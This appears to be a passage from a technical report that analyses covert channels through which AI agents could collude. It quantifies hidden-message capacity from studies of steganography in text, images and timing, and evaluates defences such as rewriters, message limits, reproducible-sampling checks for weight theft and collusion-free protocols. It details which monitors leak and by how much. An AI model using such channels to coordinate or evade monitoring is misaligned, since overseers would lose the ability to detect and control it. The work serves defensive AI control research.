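The clearest success came with a smaller payload, a four-bit string that the sender encoded as four choices between near-synonyms. Gemini recovered all 400 strings and Claude 99.3% of them, and the monitor rated both models' answers less suspicious than ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 mini recovered 75.7%. The much smaller Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, recovered 7%, about the same as guessing.

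With Qwen3 (4 billion parameters), the receiver named the correct string 90.7% of the time, but only 38.8% of the texts contained the right four choices. The receiver was therefore often correct even when the text, read by the rule, gave a different string. Either it accepted words that the checking program did not, or the string reached it in some other way. A control with a standard message, as in the Sol games, would help distinguish these explanations. Until such a control is run, Qwen3's result should not count as four bits per message.

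Small models also tended to reveal the secret. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recovered 9.3% of its secrets across eight rules, and most of the recovered secrets appeared openly in the text.

### Trained and constructed channels

Training can give a model a code it would not have developed on its own. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the trained pair passed one bit per summary without error. *Despite Instructions* cites work by Mathew and colleagues (2025) that produced collusion by updating the agents' parameters. The same work also produced collusion without changing the parameters, by having separate models study labelled examples and rewrite the agents' instructions.

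Images may hold far more hidden data than short texts, but the evidence so far comes from a channel that researchers built. In *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang hid bits using the part of an image generator that compresses a picture into a grid of numbers and turns the grid back into a picture. They made small changes to some of the numbers, converted the grid to a picture and compressed it again. At one strength of change, they recovered more than 97% of the hidden bits correctly. With stronger changes, the bits also survived screenshots, JPEG compression and downscaling by social media sites.

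If errors are random, 97% accuracy means that each hidden bit delivers about 0.81 bits of information, and a whole picture delivers that amount multiplied by the number of positions the sender alters. No agent invented the method or learned it through interaction, so the study shows what a shared image component makes possible, but not whether agents would find such a channel themselves.

The two sides don't need identical components. According to *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, decoding succeeded 99% to 100% of the time between compatible versions. At detecting the channel, monitors that saw only the pixels scored 0.61, where 0.5 means guessing, while those that could compare the picture with a reference scored a perfect 1.00.

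## Which defences lower the capacity, and by how much?

An operator can lower a covert channel's capacity by giving the sender fewer distinguishable messages to choose from, adding noise, or limiting how many messages the agents exchange. The operator can also try to break the agents' codebook, which makes the capacity harder to use but doesn't reduce it. These defences have very different effects on the 300-token message from the earlier example, which could carry up to 222.8 bits, 201.5 of them in its wording.

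### Fewer distinguishable messages

Some defences turn many versions of a message into one before the receiver sees it. If a program sorts the eight fields of the attached record alphabetically, all 40,320 possible orders become one, and the 15.3 bits they could carry fall to zero. If it also delays each message until one of two time slots instead of sixteen, timing can carry $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit instead of 4. Together these changes remove 18.3 bits, but that is only 8% of the total because they don't affect the wording.

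Capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so merging options must greatly reduce their number to lower capacity much. For example, rounding a numerical argument so that sixteen possible values become eight removes only one of four bits.

Sorting fields has no drawback if the software ignores their order anyway. With rounding, messages have to wait for their slot, and an agent that needs 51 search results may get 50. Replacing free text with a form lowers the capacity most but also restricts the agent most. A form with five fields and four permitted entries in each can carry at most 10 bits, compared with 201.5 for the text, and the agent can no longer report a problem that the form's designer did not foresee.

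A strict format also leaves the agent free to choose between valid actions. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, found that fixed formats reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. They remove the bits in field order and in alternative names for the same tool, but not those in the choice of plan. A public rule could determine the plan instead, for example by using a random number that neither agent controls. But the rule needs a complete list of valid plans, and a sender that draws up the list can influence the result by leaving some out. Tailor's system accepts only messages that come with a proof of compliance, which took a median of 27.5 seconds per turn.

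### Measured results for text, images and timing

Metere measured the capacity that remained after a filter merged or delayed an agent's outgoing traffic. The zeros in this table apply only to the encoders he built.

| Carrier | Defence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of four images | Sort by a code computed from each file | 4.6 bits | 0 |
| Lowest digit of colour values | Round 256 levels to 64 | 1 bit per value | 0 |
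| Average brightness of an image | Round to 8 levels | about 8 bits | at most 3 bits |
| Average brightness of an image | Round to 2 levels | about 8 bits | at most 1 bit |
| Send times | Round to a grid | fully open | about a fifth left |
| Send times | Release at a fixed rate | fully open | 0 |

Brightness is the only carrier whose capacity Metere could bound but not eliminate. Eliminating it would require giving every image the same average brightness, which would make dark and bright charts equally grey. A sender that encoded one bit per image still transmitted it at both settings. At the 8-level setting, twenty images could carry up to 60 bits, or 3 bits each.

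The colour results show how little a partial defence achieves. Rounding to 128 levels destroyed the lowest binary digit of each value, but a sender that used the next digit up still got everything through. Rounding to 64 levels destroyed both digits and changed no value by more than 2 out of 255. Metere also tried treating only some of the values, and found that the receiver's accuracy depended on the untouched share $u$:

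$$P_{\text{correct}} = 0.5 + 0.5u$$

If half the values stay untouched, the receiver reads 75% of the bits correctly, so the channel can still carry at least 0.19 bits per value. For the 128-by-128 test image, with one hidden bit per pixel, that adds up to about 3,100 bits.

Sorting the images reduces the capacity of their order to zero, but a sender that can produce many acceptable versions of each image can still convey the 4.6 bits by choosing versions that sort into the order it wants. Sorting therefore helps only if something else limits that choice. The filter also exempts images and sounds that carry a trusted digital signature, so a compromised program with access to the signing service could send any message this way until someone restarts it.

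For text, the filter's default setting enforces only changes that should not harm legitimate messages. It closed five carriers, including field order, but left spacing, punctuation, synonyms and blocks of encoded data fully open. Metere reports an average reduction of 60.2%, but this is a poor guide to the reduction in total capacity because a single encoded block can hold more than all the closed carriers together. Activating every stage reduced the capacity of all the tested text carriers to zero, but it may also alter or block a long code listing or a carefully formatted table.

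### What a rewriter can remove

A rewriter is a program, usually another language model, that expresses each message in its own words before the receiver sees it. Let $M'$ be the rewritten message. If the rewriter sees only the original message and public information, then

$$I(S;M' \mid K) \le I(S;M \mid K)$$

By the data-processing inequality, a rewritten message can't contain anything about the secret that the original did not, because a receiver with the original could run the rewriter itself. For the same reason, several rewriters in a row let through no more than the most restrictive of them would alone.

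The condition on what the rewriter receives matters in practice because if the company uses a second copy of the reporting agent as its rewriter and gives it the same files, the rewriter also has the audit result and could add its own hidden signal.

The inequality does not guarantee that rewriting removes anything. To see what a faithful rewriter has to leave in place, split the message into its meaning $A$ and its wording $W$:

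$$I(S;M \mid K) = I(S;A \mid K) + I(S;W \mid A,K)$$

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) defines an ideal rewriter as one that preserves a message's meaning and whose output depends on nothing else in the message. It removes the second term and leaves the first intact. If the agent signals the audit result through clause order, the rewriter removes that bit. But if the agent signals it by choosing which of four true facts to report, the rewriter has to report the same fact, so up to 2 bits get through.

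Denamganaï tested a code that depended entirely on wording. In a simulated market, the first letter of one AI seller's message told a second seller whether to keep or lower its price. A rewriter changed the first letter in 236 of 240 messages. In the main test, the total variation distance between the second seller's responses to the original and rewritten messages was 0.615, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an outsider without the code, the distance was zero. The test shows that rewriting can disrupt a fragile code, but it does not show that agents would choose such a code, because researchers supplied it and scripted the messages.

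A rewriter can also change letters without removing information. If it always replaced each opening letter with a different one, and never used the same replacement for two letters, every message would change, but a receiver that learned the replacements would lose no information.

### How much has survived rewriting

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) made the first careful measurements in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They built six schemes for hiding random bits in answers to questions. Most used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and two adapted watermarking methods. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each answer, and a decoder designed for the scheme tried to recover the bits. In almost every case, fewer than 2 bits per answer survived, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

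The result depends on the rewriter being too weak to read and preserve the hidden message but good enough to keep the answer useful. It also requires a separate check that penalises odd-looking answers, because some schemes hid data in invented acronyms that a rewriter would tend to leave unchanged. The result was also obtained with schemes that did not adapt to the rewriter's particular weaknesses.

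In one version, the rewriter also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it. This version is stricter than Denamganaï's ideal rewriter. For example, one scheme hid bits in an age that the model gave at the start of its answer. A faithful rewriter has to keep the age because it is part of the meaning, but a rewriter that keeps only relevant content can drop it.

A defence can hold the average capacity below 2 bits and still let an entire secret through in some answers. Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from how often the entire hidden string arrived intact. In a test where the schemes were meant to avoid suspicion, the acronym scheme averaged 2 bits after rewriting. Its strings were 30 bits long, so by their formula the whole string arrived in about 8% of answers. For an operator protecting a 30-bit password, that 8% matters more than the average.

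They also explain why such schemes are hard to stop. Suppose the receiver notices a hidden string of $n$ bits in a fraction $q$ of answers, and the rewriter notices and removes it equally often but in unrelated cases. The string gets through when the receiver notices it and the rewriter does not, which gives a capacity of about

$$n\,q\,(1-q)$$

For 30 bits and $q = 0.5$, this is 7.5 bits per answer. Even if both notice it 90% of the time, 2.7 bits per answer remain.

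Rewriting added about 5% to the cost of GPT-4's answers at October 2023 prices and made them take about 50% longer. The answers kept nearly all their quality on maths questions, but on general instructions quality fell by 8% by the researchers' measure. Roger and Greenblatt expected more trouble with choices that a weak rewriter can't safely replace, such as the example that illustrates an abstract idea, a large prime number in a cryptographic program, or the order of two function calls in unfamiliar code.

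Denamganaï, Mathew and colleagues (2025) later optimised one-bit strategies against rewriters, and receivers still decoded them more than 90% of the time on the same set of maths questions that Roger and Greenblatt had used. The two results are consistent, because a fair bit received with 90% accuracy carries 0.53 of a bit of information, well under 2 bits. But the later result shows that a sender can transmit that small amount reliably despite rewriting.

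Rewriting may also break the agents' current code but still let them use a different one, as happened in *Despite Instructions*, where pairs of agents learned to communicate through a rewriter.

The next table applies these defences to the example message. It assumes four characters per token, so the text is about 1.2 kilobytes long.

| Carrier | Defence | Before (bits) | After (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
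| Text | Rewriting, at 3 bits per kilobyte | 201.5 | about 3.6 |
| Field order | Sorting | 15.3 | 0 |
| Choice of plan | None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Timing | Two slots instead of sixteen | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | | 222.8 | about 6.6 |

The total falls by 97%, but an episode of 40 messages could still carry about 264 bits, enough for two 128-bit keys. The total is an estimate rather than an upper bound because the 3.6 bits are what six schemes from 2023 achieved, while the other entries in the column are upper bounds for every possible scheme.

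A rewriter can also help without removing the hidden information. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coin-flip notes from their earlier experiment, rewarding it when the Sentinel gained as much from the notes as the receiver did and penalising it when the receiver's answer changed. The trained rewriter made the hidden content readable to the Sentinel, which almost closed the gap between the Sentinel's gain and the receiver's, while a rewriter trained only to preserve answers did not close it. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits how much information a message contains but not how many readers can use it.

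### Random delays and the Pump

Random delays add noise to timing, but a sender can work around delays that have a maximum length. In the earlier example, a network that shifted messages by at most one slot still left six slots that the receiver could never confuse with one another. A sender can also wait longer than the maximum delay, so that the receiver knows the extra time was deliberate.

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, addresses how a low-security computer can send messages to a high-security one without any information flowing back. The low side needs acknowledgements to know whether its messages arrived, but a malicious program on the high side can use them to signal by varying how long it takes to reply.

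Suppose the high side answers after a time $\tau$ to send a 0 and after $2\tau$ to send a 1. Every sequence of signals ends in one or the other, so the number of different sequences that take a total time $k$ is

$$N(k) = N(k-\tau) + N(k-2\tau)$$

This is the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 per step, so the capacity is $\log_2(1.618)/\tau$, or $0.69/\tau$. If the high side can use every multiple of $\tau$, the capacity rises to $1/\tau$. If $\tau$ is one second, the channel can then carry one bit per second, enough to leak a 128-bit key in just over two minutes.

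The Pump is a trusted device between the two computers. It stores incoming messages in a buffer and acknowledges each one itself, so the high side can directly delay an acknowledgement only when the buffer is full. The Pump also adds a random delay with no maximum. It adjusts the average delay to match how quickly the high side has recently been accepting messages, which keeps the low side from filling the buffer.

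To send a clear signal, the high side has to stall until the buffer fills. But stalling raises the running average, which slows the acknowledgements that follow. Kang and Moskowitz concluded that a buffer of $n$ messages lowers the worst-case limit from $1/O$ to

$$\frac{1}{nO}$$

where $O$ is the fixed time that an acknowledgement takes. With a one-second overhead and a buffer of 50 messages, the limit is 0.02 bits per second. The 128-bit key would then take at least an hour and 47 minutes, but a full day would still allow 1,728 bits.

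The limit is less certain than the formula suggests, because it assumes that usable delays are at least $\tau$ apart. A receiver with a more precise clock could distinguish more of them. Kang and Moskowitz also gave only a qualitative argument for the case where the high side signals by shifting the running average itself, writing that they "feel" the limit still holds.

The Pump's main attraction is that it adds little delay when nobody is cheating. The low side waits, on average, about as long as the high side takes to accept a message, and it would have to wait that long anyway once an ordinary buffer filled up. An operator who wants less leakage can make the Pump slow down further as the buffer fills, for instance by doubling the average delay at 80% full and tripling it at 90%, but this begins to slow honest users too. The laboratory built the device, and Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck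 (2005), in *The Pump*, describe difficulties with manufacturing and certifying it.

The design would suit an agent that has access to secrets, receives work from less trusted agents, and sends back only confirmations. If its replies contain free text, their timing is a minor part of the problem.

### Fewer messages

Halving the number of messages from 40 to 20 halves the episode's ceiling from about 8,900 bits to 4,450, provided the messages stay the same length. If the agents instead put the same text into half as many messages, each message has 600 tokens and the wording carries as many bits as before. Only the field order, the plan and the time slot occur half as often, so the ceiling falls by less than 5%. A useful limit therefore has to cover the total text as well as the number of messages.

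A limit on messages reduces capacity less when the sender is imperfect and has to stay undetected. Under the square root law, halving the traffic still leaves 71% of the hidden bits, because the monitor also has less evidence.

A limit can also create a new carrier. If an agent may send 20 messages in any of 40 time slots, it can choose among about 138 billion patterns of used and empty slots, and its choice conveys 37 bits. The operator can prevent this by fixing the slots in advance and sending a dummy message in any slot the agent leaves empty. Metere includes dummy messages as an option but leaves them off by default because they are intrusive.

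Batching has a similar effect on timing and order. If the system collects eight messages, sorts them by a fixed rule and releases them together at a set time, the receiver can't see when the agent finished each one or in what order. Batching delays messages, which may not matter for an overnight report but would for an agent that is talking to a customer.

An operator can also limit the estimated number of hidden bits instead of the number of messages. Metere's filter gives each destination an allowance of bits that refills at a fixed rate, and deducts up to 6 bits for each character in a block of encoded data. Once the allowance runs out, the filter delays or blocks further suspicious messages. The estimates are deliberately high, so a legitimate attachment can use up the allowance. A secret hidden in ordinary-looking prose may still use very little of it.

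### Breaking the codebook

Clearing the receiver's memory or giving the sender a new partner removes part of what the agents share ($K$ in the formulas). This lowers the achieved rate until the agents agree on a new code. The entropy ceiling stays the same because the sender can still write the same messages.

In *Despite Instructions*, the accuracy of Sol pairs choosing among four summaries implies a leak of at least 0.28 bits per message after eight rounds, compared with at least 1.63 after all 24. Separating such pairs every eight rounds would therefore prevent most of the leak, as long as neither agent kept its memory. If the sender kept its memory, it could keep using its old code, and each new receiver would only have to learn it.

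Starting afresh also means deleting both the conversation and the agents' notes. In Denamganaï's market, the code appeared in the second seller's own notes in all 40 turns that Denamganaï sampled.

Deleting history doesn't remove what the models have in common. The receiver that read 13 of 16 secrets from the initials of Claude Opus 5's adjectives had no history to delete. Pairing agents from different model families might help against such codes. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had less trouble with its notes than Sentinels based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that related models may share tendencies that help with decoding, though stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the difference.

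Destroying half of a codebook may remove much less than half of its benefit. In the coin-flip experiment, a reader that knew two of the four code words still got 71% of the notes' benefit. When the notes used only two code words and the reader knew neither, it got about 30%.

Frequent resets make legitimate work harder, because agents lose track of the task as well as their covert code. The usual remedy is a handover note from the old agent to the new one, but such a note can easily hold the 4.6 bits needed to specify a codebook for four secrets.

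## Can an upper limit on the capacity be proved?

Failed decoding attempts can't set an upper limit on a channel's capacity, so a proof has to cover every possible code. The usual method is to count the different messages that could reach the receiver, regardless of the code.

### Counting what a checker accepts

Suppose a program checks each message and replaces anything not on an approved list with a standard refusal. If the receiver can see $N$ different outcomes, counting the refusal as one, each message carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, whatever key, codebook or history the agents share. The same kind of count gave the 10-bit limit on a form with five fields and four permitted entries in each, since such a form allows $4^5 = 1{,}024$ different messages.

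*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this principle to the scripts and tools that agents use. A script that always produces the same output from the same input adds no noise, so its capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs it can produce. An analyst can count these outputs from the code, and an overcount still gives a valid upper limit. A language model can write too many different texts for this count to be useful, so the proposed design places a fixed filter that passes only declared requests between the model and its tools. If the filter allows 30 exact requests and one refusal, even an attacker who controls the model's instructions can send at most $\log_2 31$ (about 5) bits per request.

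Limiting the number of different messages the receiver can see also limits one-guess leakage, but limiting the average number of bits does not. One sender in an earlier example averaged only 2 bits per message, yet revealed a random 20-bit access code in a tenth of its messages. That would be impossible if the receiver could see only four different messages, because the receiver could guess at most one code for each, and its chance of being right would be at most four in a million.

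For text, the count runs position by position. Let $A_t$ be the set of tokens that the checker would accept at position $t$, given the tokens before it. No sender can then pass more than

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits, where $|A_t|$ is the number of tokens in the set. If the checker accepts one token at the first position, four at the second and two at the third, the limit is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 bits. If the sizes differ from one response to another, the limit on mutual information is the average of this sum over the responses that the sender actually sends.

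A checker that accepts any readable and true report leaves an agent many reports to choose from, so the limit is too high to be useful. A low limit requires a checker that rejects almost everything except what an honest agent would have written.

### Rerunning the model with the same random numbers

Rinberg and colleagues built a checker of this kind to protect a model's weights. In their scenario, an attacker who has taken over the model's server hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to users. A separate system records every prompt and answer, along with the seed, the number from which the sampling software generates its random numbers. A trusted server then picks recorded answers at random and checks them with a clean copy of the model.

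Given the same prompt and seed, the clean copy should select the same token at every position. To check this without generating the answer again, the trusted server feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the model in one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position, and then works out which token the seeded random numbers would have selected. Models typically process text this way 3 to 10 times faster than they generate it.

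The two runs don't match perfectly, because computers round numbers. Adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and the order depends on details such as how many other requests the server is handling. This rarely affects the text. The software selects a token by adding seeded noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total, so a rounding difference can change the choice only when the top totals are almost equal. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that the other positions typically had only two or three candidates.

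An attacker can hide information in this legitimate variation. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate, for each token, the probability that it would be selected if rounding errors disturbed the scores. Their checker accepts the token if that probability is above a threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer acceptable tokens at each position, which lowers the capacity, but it also makes the checker reject more legitimate tokens.

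The estimate is imperfect. For the largest model they tested, it gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score, the same as a large number of absurd alternatives. A checker that accepted those tokens would have to accept almost anything. The researchers added a second test, which asks whether the token was among the model's top few candidates before the noise. With a cut-off of eight candidates, the two tests sort tokens as follows:

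| Result of the tests | Most bits the token can carry |
|---|---|
| Likely enough to win | $\log_2 \lvert A_t \rvert$, which is 0 if no other token qualifies |
| Unlikely to win, but among the top eight candidates | 3 |
| Unlikely to win and outside the top eight | about 16, since it could be any token |

They tested four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker cut the attacker's capacity to less than 0.5% of the original. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one.

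The "original capacity" appears to be the roughly 16 bits per token that a sender could pass by writing random word fragments. If so, 0.5% is 0.08 bits per token, or 40 bits in a 500-token answer. For the 300-token message in the earlier example, it is 24 bits, compared with 201.5 bits for wording that only has to look innocent. The capacity of a sender that already had to look innocent would therefore fall by a factor of about eight, not 200.

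The paper is inconsistent about how often the checker flags honest tokens by mistake. The abstract gives a rate below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, but the list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$%, or 0.01%. For honest answers of 500 tokens, a 1% rate would mean an average of five flagged tokens per answer, while a 0.01% rate would mean one per twenty answers. The smaller rate fits the researchers' formula better, because if 1% of tokens counted as carrying 16 bits each, those tokens alone would account for 1% of the original capacity, which is twice the reported total.

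### Ten bits in 500 tokens

About 2% of the tokens in these experiments were at "branching points", where rounding left more than one possible next token. Rinberg and colleagues use this figure in a simplified case, in which each position independently has a 2% chance of having two acceptable tokens and otherwise has only one. A branching point can carry $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit and every other position carries nothing, so the average limit is 0.02 bits per token. A 500-token answer has an average of ten branching points, so it can carry 10 bits on average.

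An attacker could try to exceed this average by searching for answers with more branching points. Rinberg and colleagues prove that the search gains little if three conditions hold: the receiver doesn't have the seed, the random numbers for each token depend on the tokens already chosen, and the sender has time to try only a limited number of continuations. Their proof implies, for example, that a sender that can compare 500 candidate answers of 500 tokens each has less than a 0.1% chance of finding one with 30 or more branching points. An operator who wants a limit for every answer, not just an average, should therefore allow for about 30 bits instead of 10.

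The limit also depends on how reproducible the computation is. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and recorded where the answers diverged, then repeated the test with Llama 3.1 on their own machine. The last column of the table below assumes two options at each open position.

| Setting | Positions left open | Average limit for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
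| 4o-mini, run by OpenAI | about 5% | about 25 bits |
| Simplified case above | 2% | 10 bits |
| Llama 3.1, run locally | 0.2% | 1 bit |
| Exactly reproducible computation | none | 0 bits |

The last row is achievable on fixed hardware. Karvonen and colleagues describe software that performs its additions in the same order however many requests arrive, so the trusted server can check that the two results are identical. Companies that mix several types of chip, or that keep changing their software, can't rely on this. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a less demanding improvement, in which the server settles near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

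All of these percentages except the zero are measurements, so the limits based on them are only as reliable as the tests. The 500 prompts came from ordinary conversations, and it is not known how many branching points an attacker could produce with carefully chosen prompts. Branching points may also cluster, which would violate the assumption that they are independent.

### Conditions for the limit

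The proof covers only messages that the attacker expects the trusted server to check. Random checks work well against the theft of weights, which takes very many messages. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But two agents passing a 128-bit key may need only one message. If the server checks 1% of the traffic, that message has a 99% chance of going unchecked. An operator worried about short secrets would have to check every message before delivering it.

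The sender must also have no influence over the seed. If it can generate 16 honest answers from 16 different seeds and choose which one to send, that answer will pass the check, but the choice can carry 4 bits. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require trusted random numbers and a strict limit on retries. They also assume that the logs are accurate, that nobody has tampered with the trusted server, and that the sender can't signal through timing.

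Even if all these conditions hold, the check misses any signal that the model produces by itself. Suppose the reporting agent has read the security audit and learned, over many rounds with the receiver, to mention the migration first when the audit went well. The clean copy gets the same prompt, including the audit and the history, so it also puts the migration first. The receiver learns the audit result, but the checker counts zero bits because every token matches.

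This is consistent with the proof. Let $X$ be everything the checker gives to the clean copy. The count limits $I(S;M \mid X)$, the information that the message adds about the secret for someone who already knows $X$. If the secret is part of $X$, this quantity is zero for every message. The receiver doesn't know $X$, so it learns $I(S;M \mid K)$, which can be a full bit.

Rinberg and colleagues say in a footnote that their scheme offers no defence against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. For cooperating agents, this exception covers the most worrying cases. The codes that formed in *Despite Instructions* came from the models' own choice of words, so a perfect rerun would have reproduced them. Rerunning rules out schemes that replace the sampler's random numbers with an encrypted message, but it places no limit on a code the model has learned.

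### A limit that covers the model's own choices

Proving a limit on learned codes requires comparing the message with what the agent could have sent without knowing the secret. In February 2026, Tailor proposed a protocol along these lines that separates the information an agent may use for its task from everything else it knows. The permitted information and a public random number determine a compact summary in a fixed format. A fixed program then turns the summary into text, so the wording carries no additional information.

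The agent submits the message with its metadata, tool calls, timing and any actions. A verifier checks the version of the rules, the random number, the link to earlier messages, the format, and a cryptographic proof that ties these together. If any check fails, the message never reaches the receiver.

Let $P$ be the permitted information and public random numbers, $Z_t$ the summary at turn $t$, and $M_{<t}$ the messages admitted before that turn. Let $r_t$ be the number of bits that the operator declares for channels the verifier doesn't fully close, such as timing and tool use. Over $n$ turns, Tailor's main theorem states that

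$$I(S; M_1,\ldots,M_n \mid P) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(S;Z_t \mid P, M_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t$$

The first sum is the leakage through the summaries, and the second is the declared budget for leakage through all other channels. The proof splits the total into one term per turn. It then replaces each message with the summary and the other channels that produced it, which can't lower the total because processing never adds information. Finally, it replaces the other channels' contribution with the declared budget.

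Suppose each summary lets the agent choose among four valid plans, and the operator declares 1 bit per message for timing. The limit is then 3 bits per message, or 120 bits in a 40-message episode.

A second result confirms that a free choice among $m$ valid alternatives can carry up to $\log_2 m$ bits if the receiver can see which one the sender chose, so the bound must include the choice of plan. A public rule that fixed the summary completely would reduce the first sum to zero, but the agent then could not choose which plan it follows.

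The weakest part of the limit is the declared budget. Tailor assumes that $r_t$ is correct, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it. If timing in the illustration actually carries 4 bits instead of 1, the episode can leak 240 bits even though its certified limit is 120. The work is also a preprint by a single author, so its proofs and results need independent checking.

Tailor's experiments support the warning about free choices. With small open models, a decoder's chance of naming the secret was about 35 percentage points higher than by guessing on planning and negotiation tasks, but only 2 points higher on summaries. In a separate test, a program searched for the best signalling strategy, and the worst-case leakage estimate was 2.585 bits, which equals the information in a free choice among six options.

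The experiments provide less evidence about what the proofs add, because a fixed format alone reduced the decoder's advantage to zero in the comparison of simpler defences. An operator who doesn't trust the program that produced a message can still use a proof to check that the message followed the rules, but a leakage score doesn't measure this benefit.

The proofs take a median of 27.5 seconds per turn, so fully proving an episode of 40 messages would take about 18 minutes. Tailor also tested a version that proved about every sixth turn. The other turns took a third of a millisecond each but relied on the verifier's remaining checks. Proving a language model's entire computation would take much longer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, or about 15 days for a 500-token answer.

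### Adding up limits over turns

Agents can adapt each message to the ones before it, so a limit for one message doesn't automatically extend to an episode. Tailor proves that if each turn $t$ reveals at most $b_t$ bits to a receiver that has already seen all the earlier messages, an episode of $n$ turns reveals at most $b_1 + b_2 + \cdots + b_n$ bits.

The condition about earlier messages is essential because a coin toss can link two turns, as it linked field order and timing in the earlier example. If Monday's report signals the toss and Tuesday's report signals the audit result scrambled by that toss, a receiver that remembers Monday's report learns the result on Tuesday. The correct limit for Tuesday is 1 bit, even though Tuesday's report alone reveals nothing about the result.

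Limits from counting always meet the condition, because a message with $N$ possible versions carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, whatever the receiver has seen before. An operator can therefore set a limit for the whole episode and work out how many versions each message may have. To keep 40 messages below 128 bits in total, each message may carry at most 3.2 bits, which allows nine versions. Versions that differ only in timing count separately, and sending nothing also counts as a version.

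A low limit per message can still add up to a large total. At 10 bits per message, the company whose agents send 40 messages per episode and run 500 episodes a day could certify only that they leak no more than 400 bits per episode and 200,000 bits per day.

### Removing free choice altogether

A protocol could also leave the sender only one acceptable message at each step, which would reduce every term in the sum to $\log_2 1 = 0$. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) showed that this is possible for games such as poker. Cryptography lets players deal cards without a trusted dealer, but the messages that do this have to contain randomness, which two cheating players can use to tell each other about their cards without being detected.

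Their solution is to finish all the random steps before the game starts. In the first phase, the players exchange random numbers and create keys. They can hide information in these messages, but they have no cards yet, so they can't reveal anything that they couldn't have discussed beforehand. In the second phase, every message is public, and only one valid message can announce each move. The message includes a proof that the player followed the rules, which also has only one valid form. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

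The moves themselves can still carry information. A player who publicly chooses which of five cards to replace has 32 options, so the choice can carry up to 5 bits, and two cheating players can agree on a code in advance. Lepinski and colleagues accept this because the same code would work with an honest dealer. They guarantee only that the protocol adds no further channel.

The guarantee has strict requirements:

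- The game must have a finite number of players and stages.
- Every move must be public. No collusion-free protocol exists for a version of poker in which the others learn only how many cards a player replaced.
- The players need sealed envelopes, or some other physically private channel, before the game. An honest player uses one to give each cheat a random number that the other cheat can't predict. Otherwise, the cheats could agree on their keys in advance and hide information in the proofs.
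- During the game, the players may communicate only by public broadcast. Signals through timing, or a cough at the table, remain possible.
- The cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret.

Lepinski and colleagues proved that if any one of the first three is missing, some games have no collusion-free protocol.

Agents that submit bids, cast votes or choose from a fixed menu could meet these requirements if the operator supplied the private random numbers and completed the setup before either agent read anything confidential. Later protocols cover any joint computation by sending all messages through an honest mediator, which could be the operator's server. If an agent wrote a free-text status report, the text itself would be its move in the game. A collusion-free protocol would prevent hidden signals in the encryption and proofs around the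 report, but the agent could still signal through its choice of words.

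## How many bits would a dangerous coordination need?

Suppose two of the company's agents could do damage by acting together, for example by switching off a safeguard while another system is down for repairs. The number of bits one must send the other depends on how much the receiver still has to learn.

| What the receiver has to learn | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start or wait | log₂ 2 | 1 |
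| An hour within the next 30 days | log₂ 720 | 9.5 |
| One of 1,000 plans that both agents know | log₂ 1,000 | 10 |
| A new plan of 200 words | 1,200 characters at 1 bit each | 1,200 |
| A terabyte of model weights | 10¹² bytes at 8 bits each | 8 trillion |

Choosing one of 1,000 known plans takes 10 bits however long the plans are, because the message only has to identify an entry on a list. A new plan has to be spelled out. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated from the results that English contains roughly one bit per character. A model's weights are mostly numbers the receiver can't guess, so the sender has to transmit almost all of them.

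### Only what the receiver can't infer

Let $X$ be what the receiver has to learn and $K$ everything it already knows. On average, no code can convey $X$ reliably in fewer than

$$H(X \mid K)$$

bits, which is the uncertainty that remains given $K$. If the receiver is already 90% sure which of the 1,000 plans the sender will choose, and the other 999 are equally likely, this uncertainty is only 1.5 bits instead of 10.

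A new plan can also take fewer than 1,200 bits. At four characters per token, a 200-word plan is about 300 tokens, the length of the message in the earlier example. Llama 3's answers had an entropy of 0.67 bits per token, so a plan that the receiver's own model might well have written in the same situation would take about 200 bits. A plan with surprising content would take more.

Sometimes the agents need no message at all. If both already intend to act when the next software release goes out, the release is the trigger, and limiting the traffic between them has no effect. But the receiver can't learn from a public event something that only the sender knows, such as the result of the audit.

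### Focal points

Agents may not even need an earlier agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such choices are the Schelling points mentioned earlier, also called focal points.

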